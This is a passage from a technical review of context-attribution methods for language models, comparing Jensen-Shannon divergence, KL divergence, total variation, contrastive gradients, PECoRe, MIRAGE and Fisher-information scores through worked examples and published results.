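$$\mathrm{JSD}(c_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{|R|} \mathrm{JSD}\big(P_j,\, Q_j^{(i)}\big),$$

where $|R|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The sentence with the highest score is the one that the method names as the source.

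The individual terms of the sum show where in the response a sentence mattered. In the mosquito response, the peak at "two" makes sense because the query already contains "mosquito" and "wings", so the model hardly needs the passage to produce them. Li and colleagues show the same breakdown for a question about who founded the Burntisland Shipbuilding Company, a Scottish shipyard. The response was a long sentence that named the brothers Amos and Wilfrid Ayre and gave the date and purpose of the yard. The divergence was concentrated on "Am", "Wil", "Ay" and "re", which are fragments of the brothers' names. These two cases are hand-picked, but in both the divergence peaks on the words that answer the question.

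The total covers the whole response, including parts that don't answer the query. In a medical example, the query is why pregnant women should not take ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs. One sentence in the passage states that the drugs harm the fetus. Another lists two serious side effects, high potassium and rapid swelling, without connecting them to pregnancy. The model combined the two and described the side effects as dangers of taking the drugs while pregnant. The sentence about the fetus scored 20.31 and the one about side effects 16.71. A third sentence, which only states what the drugs are for, scored 9.83, presumably because the response opens by repeating it.

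Li and colleagues present this as a case where the top-scoring sentence supports the response, and it does. The second score belongs to the side-effects sentence, which doesn't support what the model wrote but is very likely the source of the mistake.

Jensen-Shannon divergence can understate the importance of a fact that the context states more than once. One query asked for the date of birth of the person who was part of Ratata, a Swedish pop group, so answering it required both the singer's identity and his birth date. The sentence with the birth date scored 18.64, and the one saying that he fronted the group scored 0.11. Another sentence in the context also connects him to the group, so deleting either one left that link in place. Li and colleagues suggest that such a ranking might help to trace the model's reasoning path, but here it makes a necessary fact look unimportant.

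### Inside the model

JSD can also rank parts of the network. Each layer has an attention step, made up of several heads that work in parallel, followed by a step called an MLP. The logit lens passes the output of one head or MLP through the model's final matrix and softmax to get a distribution over the vocabulary. Li and colleagues computed this distribution with the full context and again without the top-ranked sentence, and ranked the components by the JSD between the two. Most of the top-ranked components were in the middle and upper layers. Masking the top ten heads changed the response distributions by 2.23 on average, and masking ten random heads changed them by 1.53, though the random figure has a spread of 0.76. On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, they also turned down the top components by up to 30% when those components were moving the prediction away from the response. The share of answers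 that contradicted the correct answer, even though the attributed context contained it, fell from 13.4% to 8.2%. Doing the same with random components reduced it only to 12.7%. This suggests that the ranking finds components that matter, but the scores are harder to interpret because the model never chooses a token from the output of a single head.

### Against gradients and linear surrogates

Li and colleagues object to gradient methods mainly because of the computation they require, which has to be measured and depends on the gradient method and the number of sentences. They also group gradient methods with corroborative ones, which look for text that supports the response. That grouping seems wrong, because a gradient depends on the model's own computation, and two models that gave the same response to the same passage could have quite different gradients. Saturation is a stronger argument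 against gradient methods than either of these.

In ContextCite, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues delete many random combinations of sentences, record the probability of the response each time, and fit a linear model that predicts this probability (on a suitable scale) from which sentences were present. Each sentence's score is its weight in the linear model, which is called a surrogate because it stands in for the language model. Li and colleagues object that the surrogate can miss or smooth over nonlinear effects, whereas JSD is computed from the actual shift in the output.

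ARC-JSD gives the exact effect of removing one sentence when all the others are present, whereas the surrogate gives an approximate effect averaged over many contexts, including some that are missing other sentences too. If a second sentence repeats the same fact, the exact effect of deleting the first may be close to zero even though the averaged effect is large. Both methods therefore lose some information, ARC-JSD because it deletes only one sentence at a time and the surrogate because it smooths over many contexts.

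ARC-JSD also differs from ContextCite's linear surrogate in what it measures after a deletion. ContextCite uses the probability of the response the model gave, while ARC-JSD uses the probabilities of everything the model could have said. Suppose that "two" has a probability of 0.6 with and without a sentence, but that deleting the sentence moves the remaining 0.4 from "four" to "six". A score based only on the response "two" is zero, while the JSD is 0.4 bits. Whether the sentence counts as influential depends on whether the question is about everything the model might have said or only about the response it gave.

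### Against KL divergence

Like JSD and unlike the linear surrogate, KL divergence compares whole distributions. It also takes the same amount of computation as JSD, but Li and colleagues reject it because it has no upper limit and its value depends on the order of the two distributions.

In the earlier example, a deletion cut the probability of "two" from 0.9 to one in a million, giving a KL divergence of about 17 bits. If the deletion had cut it to one in a billion, the KL divergence would be about 26 bits, but the JSD is 0.76 bits in both cases. For most purposes the JSD is better here, since "two" has gone from likely to practically impossible either way, and the extra nine bits of KL divergence could outweigh everything else in a long response. Li and colleagues add that unbounded scores can't be compared across layers, where near-zero probabilities are common.

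Their second point is that swapping the order of the two distributions in KL divergence can change how sentences rank. They give no numbers, but an example is easy to construct. Suppose "two" has a probability of 0.9 and "four" has 0.1. Deleting sentence A lowers "two" to 0.5, and deleting sentence B raises it to 0.9999. The KL divergence of the full distribution from the ablated one is 0.53 bits for A and 0.86 for B, so B ranks first. In the other order, it is 0.74 for A and 0.15 for B, so A ranks first. JSD also ranks A first, with 0.15 bits against 0.05 for B.

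There is at least one possible reason to prefer the KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ for attribution, although Li and colleagues conclude that there is no principled reason to prefer either order. This divergence is the average of $\log P(v) - \log Q(v)$ over tokens $v$ drawn from $P$. Since the model also draws its response from $P$, the divergence is the expected leave-one-out score before the model chooses a token. Someone who already uses log-probability for leave-one-out therefore has a reason to use this order, but must accept that the divergence has no upper limit.

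JSD is insensitive to arbitrary shifts in the logits, which Li and colleagues list as an advantage. Every other measure computed from probabilities, including KL divergence, also has this property.

### Against total variation

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_v |P(v) - Q(v)|.$$

Total variation distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike KL divergence, it is symmetric and never exceeds 1. Li and colleagues call it too coarse because it ignores where the probability moved.

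Li and colleagues illustrate this with three tokens that have probabilities of 0.52, 0.43 and 0.05. In one case, deleting text moves 0.05 from the third token to the second, and the first token remains the most likely. In the other, it moves 0.05 from the first token to the second. The second token is then the most likely, so a model that always picks the top token would generate it instead of the first. Total variation is 0.05 in both cases, but they argue that a good measure should give the second change more weight.

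The paper doesn't calculate the JSD for its example. The JSD is 0.026 bits for the harmless change and 0.0019 bits for the one that flips the output. JSD does distinguish the two cases, but in the wrong direction, since the harmless change scores about 14 times higher.

The same thing happens with a confident prediction. If a deletion moves 5% of the probability from one set of rare tokens to other rare tokens that had none, leaving the first set with none, the JSD is 0.05 bits. If the deletion instead lowers the top token from 0.90 to 0.85 and raises another token from 0.05 to 0.10, the JSD is only about 0.0066 bits.

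| Change caused by the deletion | Total variation | JSD (bits) | New top token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.52, 0.43, 0.05) to (0.52, 0.48, 0) | 0.05 | 0.026 | No |
| (0.52, 0.43, 0.05) to (0.47, 0.48, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.0019 | Yes |
| 0.05 moves between separate rare tokens | 0.05 | 0.050 | No |
| Top token 0.90 to 0.85, rival 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0066 | No |

The guessing game explains the pattern. A token that is possible under only one distribution reveals the coin flip completely, however rare the token is, while a token whose probability goes from 0.52 to 0.47 reveals almost nothing. JSD responds to the relative change in a token's probability, and relative changes are greatest among rare tokens. In bits, JSD can never be larger than total variation, and the two are equal in the extreme case where probability moves from some rare tokens to others that were impossible before, leaving the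 first ones impossible.

So the argument against total variation fails, and on this count JSD is worse. Yet when Li and colleagues tested the distances on three question-answering datasets, JSD gave the best trade-off between accuracy and computation. A better explanation may be that JSD gives less weight to slight shifts, though Li and colleagues did not test this. For changes spread over common tokens, JSD shrinks faster than total variation as the change gets smaller. Suppose that deleting one sentence causes the 0.90-to-0.85 shift at each of 20 response tokens, and deleting another causes only the large shift from "two" to "four" in the three-token example, at a single position. Total variation adds up to 1.0 for the first sentence and 0.6 for the second, while JSD adds up to 0.13 bits for the first and 0.32 for the second. If the sentence that matters usually changes a few tokens a lot,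 as with "two" and the Ayre brothers, JSD will find it more often than total variation will.

### Distances between tokens

JSD, KL divergence and total variation ignore how similar tokens are, but Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can take this into account. Wasserstein distance is the smallest total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where each movement counts as the amount of probability moved times a chosen distance between the two tokens. MMD uses a kernel, a function that assigns a similarity to every pair of tokens.

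Li and colleagues object that someone has to choose the distances between tokens for Wasserstein, or the kernel for MMD, and that the choice decides the result. If the distance is the number of letters to change, "Paris" is closer to "Party" than to "Lyon". If it is the distance between embeddings, it ignores how a token's meaning depends on its context. With a kernel that counts each token as similar only to itself, MMD reduces to the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities, which gives both changes in the three-token example the same score, as total variation does. An exact Wasserstein calculation also takes a number of steps that grows with the cube of the vocabulary's size, which is prohibitive for 152,000 tokens. Faster approximations exist, but they add settings that can change how the sentences rank.

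These are good practical reasons for leaving similarity out, but doing so treats all pairs of tokens as equally different. Suppose "two" has a probability of 0.9, and "2" and "six" have 0.05 each. The JSD is 0.67 bits whether a deletion swaps the probabilities of "two" and "2" or those of "two" and "six", although only the second swap makes the answer wrong. For questions with a few possible answers, one can first add up the probabilities of equivalent tokens, as Liu, Ding and colleagues did with the spellings of "HIGH" and "LOW". Open-ended responses have no short list of possible answers to group in this way.

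### Support and opposition score alike

JSD is never negative, so it can't show whether a sentence made the response more or less likely. Suppose a version of the mosquito passage mentions wings in one sentence and legs in another, and the model gives "two" a probability of 0.70 and "six" a probability of 0.30. Deleting the sentence about wings lowers the probability of "two" to 0.40, while deleting the sentence about legs raises it to 0.93. The JSD is about 0.067 bits in both cases, so someone who used it to choose citations could cite the sentence about legs, which made the correct answer less likely.

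Like the norm of a gradient, JSD has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a sentence made the response more or less likely. But the two runs used to compute JSD also give the probability of each response token, so the signed leave-one-out score can be calculated without running the model again. The score is +0.81 bits for the sentence about wings and −0.41 bits for the one about legs. A tool could rank sentences by JSD and take the sign from this score.

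On question-answering datasets, most passages either help or are irrelevant, so a ranking without signs loses little. It loses more when the context contains contradictory documents or a document planted by an attacker.

### When every score is low

Some sentence always ranks first, even if none made any difference. Li and colleagues therefore propose that if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, which they describe as roughly the median noise, the software should label the answer "low-evidence" and report that the model used no passage. It could also search again or warn the user. They interpret uniformly low scores as a sign that the model answered from memory or that the retrieved passages were irrelevant.

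Declining to name a source is sensible, since forcing a choice among meaningless scores would be worse, but the threshold of 0.02 is harder to defend. For a single token with one alternative, it corresponds to a fall in probability from 0.90 to about 0.78, which seems reasonable. When two tokens have similar probabilities, a much smaller change can alter the answer. In Li and colleagues' example, the probabilities shift from (0.52, 0.43, 0.05) to (0.47, 0.48, 0.05), which changes the most likely token but gives a JSD of only 0.0019 bits. If that were the only change in the response, the software would report that the model had used no passage, even though deleting the sentence would have produced a different answer.

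Long responses can cause the opposite error because the cut-off applies to a sum over the response. A five-token response stays below it if the average is under 0.004 bits per token, while a 200-token response needs an average under 0.0001. With the same noise at every token, a long enough response would exceed the cut-off from noise alone. Averaging over tokens would remove this dependence on length but dilute a real effect on a single word. Taking the largest value at any one token might work better when the answer depends on one word. If the context repeats a fact, every score can be low even if the model relied on that fact.

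### Scores above the maximum

Another problem is that at least one published score is too high for the length of the response. For the shipyard question, Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, responded "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre.", and Li and colleagues report a JSD of 41.86 for the top sentence. Each token can contribute at most 1 bit, so the response would need at least 42 tokens, but it has only 22 characters, counting spaces and the full stop. Even if every character were a separate token, the sum couldn't exceed 22 bits, and with natural logarithms the limit would be lower.

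The score of 41.86 therefore can't be the quantity the formula defines. Taking square roots, as SciPy does, wouldn't explain it, because the square root is also at most 1 for each token. A constant scale factor might explain it, but the paper mentions none and gives no unit for these scores. Any scale factor should appear in the code, which Ruizhe Li, the first author, has published on GitHub under the name ruizheliUOA.

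The paper contains another set of impossible figures. Li and colleagues check their ranking of the model's components using Spearman correlations, which measure how well two rankings agree and can't be higher than 1, but the printed values run from 6.65 to 8.06. The values would be plausible if divided by ten, but that correction is a guess.

A constant factor wouldn't change how the sentences rank, but it could change which ones fall below the cut-off. In the Ratata example, a sentence praising the singer's songwriting scores 0.02, exactly at the proposed limit. If the published scores are larger than the true divergences by some unknown factor, no one can tell from them how often a real response would fall below 0.02 bits.

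## Using divergence to choose output tokens and gradients to trace them

Running the model again without any of the context gives a divergence at every token of the response. For the mosquito question, this would probably show that "two" depended on the passage and that "mosquito" did not, since the query already contains that word. It wouldn't show which words of the passage mattered, and finding them by deletion would take another run for each word. A backward pass scores all the context words at once, but someone must first choose a response token to explain.

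Some researchers therefore use divergence to choose the response tokens, then gradients to trace each one back to the context. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) developed this procedure, called PECoRe, for translation in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*. Qi and colleagues adapted it to retrieval-augmented generation as MIRAGE. Both build on contrastive attribution, which explains why a model produced one token instead of another.

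### "Barking" instead of "crying"

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) starts with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 completes with "barking". Input times gradient usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word explains why the prediction is a verb ending in "-ing", but not why the verb is "barking". A single score combines the effects of grammar, meaning and everything else that influenced the choice.

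Yin and Neubig add a second token, the foil, and explain why the model preferred the target to the foil. With logits $z_t$ for the target and $z_f$ for the foil, the gradient for input token $i$ becomes

$$g_i^* = \nabla_{e_i}(z_t - z_f),$$

and its norm, or its product with the embedding, gives the score as before. Whatever raises both logits equally cancels out. Suppose "from" has an input-times-gradient score of 2.0 for "barking" and 1.9 for "crying", while "dog" has 0.8 and 0.1. For "barking" alone, "from" ranks first. For "barking" instead of "crying", "from" scores 0.1 and "dog" scores 0.7. These numbers are invented, but in the real example "dog" did stand out when the foil was "crying", and "stop" did when it was "walking".

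The contrastive method was tested on sentences in which grammar dictates a word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves", where "herself" would be wrong. A good explanation should rank "teenagers" high. On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, ordinary scores did not always beat random ones, while contrastive scores mostly did, and the improvement tended to be larger when the deciding word was further from the prediction. This is mainly evidence that the explanations are plausible, since the model could also have picked up the plural from "Many" or "were". Explanations helped only slightly in a separate study, in which ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with input times gradient and 65.6% with its contrastive version.

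A good foil can be hard to find. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to explain mistakes that small Qwen3 models made on four benchmarks. The target was the first wrong token, and the foil had to be a token that would lead the model to a correct answer. They required the target's logit to exceed the foil's by more than 1. They found suitable pairs for 41% of the failures on the mathematics benchmark but only 17% to 21% on the other three.

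They traced each pair with a refined form of input times gradient and judged by eye whether the scores revealed the problem. The scores usually did on the three benchmarks outside mathematics. For example, one model wrote a comma after the user had forbidden commas, and the scores showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not made the comma less likely. The scores did not explain many of the mathematical errors.

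### "Elles" instead of "ils"

PECoRe's foil is the token the model would produce next without the context. In one example, a translation model that saw the preceding sentences wrote "Sont-elles à l'hôtel ?" ("Are they at the hotel?"), using the feminine "they". Given the sentence alone, it would have written "Ils sont à l'hôtel ?", with the masculine "they" and a different word order. PECoRe keeps the first translation fixed by teacher forcing and compares the model's output distributions with and without the context at each token. After "Sont-", the model without context would produce "ils" instead of "elles", so "ils" becomes the foil.

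Sarti and colleagues also tried using gradients for the first step, choosing the output tokens. For each translated token, they computed the context's share of the total gradient norm, but a high share was a poor indicator of which tokens people had marked as depending on context. KL divergence did as well as or better than measures based only on the generated token's probability. The gradient result is the best evidence for choosing tokens with divergence and using gradients only to trace them, because it shows that gradients on the context can be large even for a token that did not need the context.

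They then ran PECoRe on ordinary Wikipedia text. One model translated the rugby score "26-00" as "26:00" when given the context and as "26" without it. PECoRe traced the error to "10:00", the kick-off time in the preceding sentence. Another translation used the feminine "elles" for a king and a princess, and PECoRe traced the pronoun to the "mob of market women" who had forced them back to Paris. Someone testing for known translation problems might have checked the pronoun but probably wouldn't have checked for the colon.

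### From tokens to citations

In MIRAGE the context is a set of retrieved documents, and the result is a list of citations. The method works as follows:

1. Generate the response with the documents in the prompt. Remove all the documents, keep the response fixed, and compute the KL divergence of the original distribution from the new one at every response token.
2. Select the tokens whose divergence is at least the mean plus one standard deviation.
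3. For each selected token $r_j$, take as the foil $r'_j$ the token that the model would have produced at that position without the documents.
4. Score each context token $i$ by $\lVert \nabla_{e_i}\big(p(r_j) - p(r'_j)\big) \rVert_2$, with the documents back in the prompt for both probabilities.
5. Keep the top three context tokens, or the top 5%, and cite the documents that contain them. A sentence receives the citations of all its selected tokens.

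It matters that both probabilities in step 4 come from the run with the documents. A probability from the other run doesn't depend on the documents at all, so its gradient with respect to their words is zero and the foil drops out. Taken literally, one of the two targets that Sarti and colleagues tested has this flaw, since it subtracts a probability computed without context. Their other target is the KL divergence itself. If $P$ is the distribution with context and $P^{\varnothing}$ the one without, its gradient is

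$$\nabla_{e_i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P^{\varnothing}) = \sum_v \log_2 \frac{P(v)}{P^{\varnothing}(v)}\, \nabla_{e_i} P(v).$$

This target gives a token a positive weight if the context made it more likely and a negative weight if the context made it less likely, so it compares tokens across the whole vocabulary and doesn't need a foil. The two targets were about equally good at finding the context words that people had marked.

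MIRAGE's formula fails when the selected token is still the model's top choice without the documents. Suppose that removing the documents lowers the probability of "two" from 0.95 to 0.70. The divergence may be large enough to select "two", but the foil is also "two". The difference between target and foil is then always zero, and so is every score. The software would need to use a different foil, such as the second most likely token, or use the KL target instead.

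Because the score is a norm, it also doesn't show whether a document pushed the model toward the chosen token or toward the foil, so MIRAGE may cite a document that supports the other answer.

### A threshold set by the response itself

The threshold in step 2 depends on the other tokens of the response. If four tokens in a five-token response have divergences of 2 bits each and the fifth has zero, the threshold is 2.4 bits and MIRAGE traces nothing, although the context drove most of the response. If four tokens have 0.01 bits and the fifth has 0.03, the threshold is 0.022 bits and MIRAGE traces the fifth token, although the context hardly affected the response. A fixed threshold avoids both errors, but someone has to choose it. Qi and colleagues used labelled examples to choose one in a calibrated version of MIRAGE.

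Replacing KL with JSD would change which tokens pass the threshold. Suppose that in a 20-token response, removing the context lowers one token's probability from 0.9 to one in a million and changes another as much as "two" changed in the earlier three-token example. At each of the other 18 positions, the top token falls only from 0.90 to 0.85 while a rival rises from 0.05 to 0.10. The KL divergences are 17.5, 1.2 and 0.024 bits, so the threshold is 4.8 bits and only the first token passes. The JSDs are 0.76, 0.32 and 0.007 bits, so the threshold is 0.23 bits and the first two pass. JSD would therefore let MIRAGE trace a moderate shift in a response that also contains an extreme one. Sarti and colleagues did not include JSD in their comparison, so it's unclear whether tracing the extra tokens would improve the results. JSD would not help with the five-token examples, because the problem there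 is that the threshold is relative.

### Tests against human labels and self-citation

Qi and colleagues published their tests in 2024, using models that are now old. The first test used XOR-AttriQA, a set of factual questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu, for which people had marked whether each retrieved document supported the answer. MIRAGE needs the prompt that led to the answer, but the dataset doesn't record the order of the documents. Qi and colleagues therefore shuffled the documents up to 200 times per question until the model reproduced its answer, and kept the 1,144 of 4,720 test examples for which this worked.

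The baseline was TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters that predicts whether a document implies a statement.

| Method | Agreement with human labels (%) |
|---|---|
| TRUE, original languages | 68.0 |
| TRUE, after translation into English | 84.2 |
| MIRAGE, uncalibrated, top 3 | 79.0 |
| MIRAGE, uncalibrated, top 5% | 83.4 |
| MIRAGE, calibrated, top 3 | 84.8 |
| MIRAGE, calibrated, top 5% | 86.7 |

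MIRAGE did about as well as TRUE without a second model or a translator. But the labels show whether a document supports the answer, not whether it influenced the model's output. On the full dataset, where Qi and colleagues used only the first step of MIRAGE on one document at a time, the calibrated version reached 86.9%, compared with 94.1% for a much larger language model trained to judge support.

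The second test compared MIRAGE with self-citation, in which the prompt tells the model to write citations as it answers. It used ELI5, a collection of open-ended questions from Reddit, with five documents for each question. Qi and colleagues generated self-cited answers with two 7-billion-parameter models, deleted the citations, and used MIRAGE to add new ones. They had no human labels, so they used TRUE to judge which citations were correct.

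| Model | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Self-citation | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr | MIRAGE, top 3 | 38.3 | 46.2 | 41.9 |
| Zephyr | MIRAGE, top 5% | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| LLaMA 2 | Self-citation | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| LLaMA 2 | MIRAGE, top 3 | 21.8 | 29.6 | 25.1 |
| LLaMA 2 | MIRAGE, top 5% | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

Most of MIRAGE's gain over the models' own citations is in recall, and much of it probably comes from how often the models cited nothing. Zephyr left 54.5% of its sentences without a citation and LLaMA 2 left 62.4%, and such sentences score zero. When LLaMA 2 did cite, its citations were more precise than MIRAGE's. When the prompt did not ask for citations, MIRAGE's F1 fell to 34.1 for Zephyr and 20.6 for LLaMA 2, although MIRAGE does not use the citations a model writes. Qi and colleagues suspect that without the instruction the models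 relied less on the documents.

### A keypad code at the library

TRUE is a weak evaluator for these tests. One ELI5 query asked how the bar code in a library book sets off the alarm. A retrieved document was about burglar alarms instead, and explained that entering a code on the keypad stops the siren if someone sets it off by accident. Zephyr generated the sentence "False alarms can be prevented by entering the code on the keypad" and cited this document. TRUE classified the sentence as entailed by the document, while MIRAGE cited nothing.

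Qi and colleagues judge MIRAGE correct, because stopping a siren is not the same as preventing a false alarm. In another run, the model wrote about cancelling the alarm with a password, which the document does support, and MIRAGE cited the document. The two examples show that TRUE can treat shared words as support.

This is a strange success for a contributive method, though. People who borrow library books don't have keypad codes, so Zephyr very probably garbled an idea from the document. If so, the document caused the sentence without supporting it, and MIRAGE should have cited the document. The missing citation may only mean that no token in the sentence stood out enough to pass the threshold.

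TRUE can also count a citation as an error when MIRAGE has detected a real influence. A response about overbooked flights mentioned "a report from Science ABC", a website named in the titles of two of the documents. MIRAGE cited both, but TRUE counted one citation as an error because that document didn't contain the facts in the sentence. Its title may well have made the name more likely, though, because language models tend to raise the probability of words that appear anywhere in the context. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this effect contextual entrainment. MIRAGE's last step then cites the document for the whole sentence, even if it influenced only the name.

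Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, confirmed that self-citation has its own problems. They repeated the planting experiment of Wallat and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control without planted words. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. When the researchers copied "Heath Ledger plays the" from its answer into a summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead. Citations moved like this for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. Other teams had used reinforcement learning to train three versions of the model to search and answer correctly, but these versions did no better.

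Khan and Bhuyan infer that the model did not use the summary. As in the earlier experiment, the planted words may have influenced the answer, and a gradient at "Heath" could help show whether they did. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues more generally that you can't tell from inputs and outputs alone whether a citation is faithful, and looks for the attention heads and MLP layers that produce citations.

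### Later uses

The Inseq toolkit offers PECoRe as a single command. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (Candussio, 2026) uses gradient-based attribution to keep only the context sentences that influenced the output. It then passes them to a model that drafts, criticises and revises its answer.

Other researchers have compared distributions without using gradients. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) compares predictions from a long context with predictions from only its most recent part, and raises the probability of tokens that the longer context makes more likely. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) uses JSD for tracing as well, by deleting one earlier word at a time from a model's written reasoning and measuring how much the prediction at a later word shifts. In its examples from Qwen-3.5-4B, a few words had most of the influence, and some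 of them were far back in the text. Divergence can therefore be used both to choose output tokens and to trace them, if there is enough compute for a separate run for every word.

### Tokens that are never traced

The first step misses any token that is equally likely with and without the context. In a demonstration of Inseq, Sarti and colleagues gave a small model documents about Hawaii and a question. PECoRe traced a side remark about the population of other islands and the response's references to the documents, but not the answer. The model still answered correctly when they asked the question without the documents.

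Translation models often choose the right word without relying on context. After training to use context, the larger of the two OpusMT models in the PECoRe study chose the right pronoun in 83% of cases on one dataset, but only 58% of cases were right with the context and wrong without it. In the other 25%, the model was right without the context too, because its defaults, such as the masculine, happened to be correct.

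If the context made no difference, tracing nothing is correct by the contributive standard, although Trinh and colleagues would still want a helpful passage to score highly. In other cases, tracing nothing is wrong even by that standard. A model may be able to name Berlin as the capital of Germany from memory, yet copy the name from a document in the prompt. Removing the document then barely changes the output distribution, so JSD is close to zero and the first step skips a token that the document produced. Two documents can also cancel out, one making "two" more likely and the other making it less likely by the same amount, which again leaves JSD close to zero.

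Gradients might reveal these influences, but MIRAGE computes them only for tokens that pass the first step. Running the second step on every token would remove this filter, but it would require one backward pass per token. A top-3 rule would also return three context words for every token, even when none of them influenced it.

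## Gradients of the whole output distribution

MIRAGE requires deleting the documents to select response tokens, and a foil to trace each one. A more direct method would change each context token slightly and measure how far the whole output distribution moves. The derivative of that divergence is zero for every context token, though, so it cannot be used to score them.

The gradient of KL divergence or JSD between a model's output and a frozen copy of that output is zero for every context token, including "wings" and "mosquito". Before any nudge, the two distributions are identical, so both divergences are at their minimum of zero, where a smooth function has zero gradient. The KL target in PECoRe avoids this problem because it compares the output with what the model predicts without the context, and those two distributions already differ.

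### The second-order term

The divergence still rises as the nudge grows, and it rises faster for some tokens than for others. Let $P$ be the output distribution for the real prompt, $Q$ the distribution after a tiny change $\delta$ to the embedding of token $i$, and $d_v = Q(v) - P(v)$ the change in the probability of token $v$. With natural logarithms and the approximation $\ln(1+x) \approx x - x^2/2$,

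$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = -\sum_v P(v) \ln\Big(1 + \frac{d_v}{P(v)}\Big) \approx -\sum_v d_v + \frac12 \sum_v \frac{d_v^2}{P(v)}.$$

Both distributions add up to 1, so the changes $d_v$ add up to zero and the first-order term disappears. Only the squared term remains.

JSD is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. The midpoint is half as far from each distribution as they are from each other. Halving a change divides its square by four, so each KL divergence, and therefore the JSD, is about $\tfrac18 \sum_v d_v^2/P(v)$.

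Take $P = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $Q = (0.6, 0.4)$. The sum of $d_v^2/P(v)$ is 0.04, so the KL divergence should be about 0.02 nats and the JSD about 0.005 nats. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits.) The exact values are 0.0204 and 0.0051.

To express this in terms of the embedding, replace $d_v$ by its linear approximation, $\nabla_{e_i} P(v) \cdot \delta$. The result is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\, \delta^\top F_i\, \delta, \qquad \mathrm{JSD} \approx \tfrac18\, \delta^\top F_i\, \delta, \qquad F_i = \sum_v P(v)\, \nabla_{e_i} \ln P(v)\, \big(\nabla_{e_i} \ln P(v)\big)^\top.$$

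$F_i$ is the Fisher information matrix for token $i$'s embedding. *Fisher Information and Mutual Information Constraints* (2021) also interprets it as a second-order approximation of either divergence. In bits, the factor is 0.72 instead of ½ for KL divergence and 0.18 instead of ⅛ for JSD. *Robust Quantum Sensing with Multiparameter Decorrelation* (2024), a physics paper, defines JSD with base-2 logarithms but still gives the natural-log factor of ⅛.

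For tiny nudges, JSD is therefore a quarter of KL divergence, so the two rank tokens the same way. The objections to KL, that it has no upper limit and depends on the order of the distributions, matter only for larger changes. Total variation, by contrast, grows in proportion to the size of the nudge and has a sharp corner at zero, so it has no gradient there.

The formula also has a simple reading in terms of logits. If the nudge changes the logit of token $v$ by $a_v$, then

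$$\delta^\top F_i\, \delta = \sum_{u<v} P(u)\,P(v)\,(a_u - a_v)^2,$$

where the sum runs over all pairs of tokens in the vocabulary. In effect, every token serves as a foil for every other, and likely pairs count most. If only two tokens have any real chance, the sum has a single term, and Fisher information ranks context tokens exactly as the norm of the contrastive gradient does. With many likely tokens, it removes the need to pick one target and one foil.

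### One direction, one backward pass

Computing $F_i$ from its definition would take a backward pass for every token in the vocabulary, or about 152,000 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. *Jacobian Scopes* avoids this by splitting the calculation at the model's last hidden state, the list of numbers $y$ that the final matrix $W$ turns into logits. The Jacobian $J_i = \partial y / \partial e_i$ holds the derivative of every component of $y$ with respect to every component of token $i$'s embedding. Computing all of it would still take one backward pass per component of $y$, often thousands. Liu and colleagues instead choose a direction $v$ in the space of $y$ and define the influence of token $i$ as

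$$\lVert v^\top J_i \rVert_2.$$

Since $v^\top y$ is a single number, one backward pass gives the scores of all the context tokens. For a short translation prompt on a workstation graphics card, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass took 0.069 seconds.

The choice of direction determines what the score explains.

| Variant | Direction $v$ | Attribution target |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | $w_t$, the row of $W$ for token $t$ | The logit of $t$ |
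| Fisher Scope | $u_1$, the most sensitive direction of $y$ | The whole output distribution |
| Temperature Scope | $\hat y = y / \lVert y \rVert_2$ | The model's confidence |

Semantic Scope is ordinary gradient saliency with a logit as the target. Liu and colleagues tried it on instructions about how a model should behave. For LLaMA-3.2 1B, the word "deceive" in the instructions had the strongest influence on the logit of "truthful", and "argue" had the strongest influence on the logit of "nice". These links are sensible, although the scores have no sign and so don't show whether a word raised or lowered the logit.

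Fisher Scope starts from the Fisher information for $y$, which has a closed form:

$$F_y = W^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big) W,$$

where $p$ is the list of output probabilities. Its top eigenvector, $u_1$, is the direction in which a small change to $y$ moves the output distribution the most. Finding it takes some linear algebra but no further pass through the network.

The matrix for a context token follows from the one for $y$: $F_i = J_i^\top F_y J_i$. This is the exact second derivative of the KL divergence at the original prompt, even though it contains only first derivatives of a highly nonlinear network. The chain rule also produces a term for the network's own curvature, but that term is multiplied by the first derivative of the divergence, which is zero at the original prompt.

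### The other 63%

If a nudge of length $\varepsilon$ points in a random direction, the average KL divergence is about $\varepsilon^2/(2d)$ times the trace of $F_i$, where $d$ is the number of components in the embedding. Liu and colleagues call the trace the total information of token $i$. It splits into contributions from all the eigenvectors $u_k$ of $F_y$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_k$:

$$\mathrm{tr}(F_i) = \sum_k \lambda_k\, \lVert u_k^\top J_i \rVert_2^2.$$

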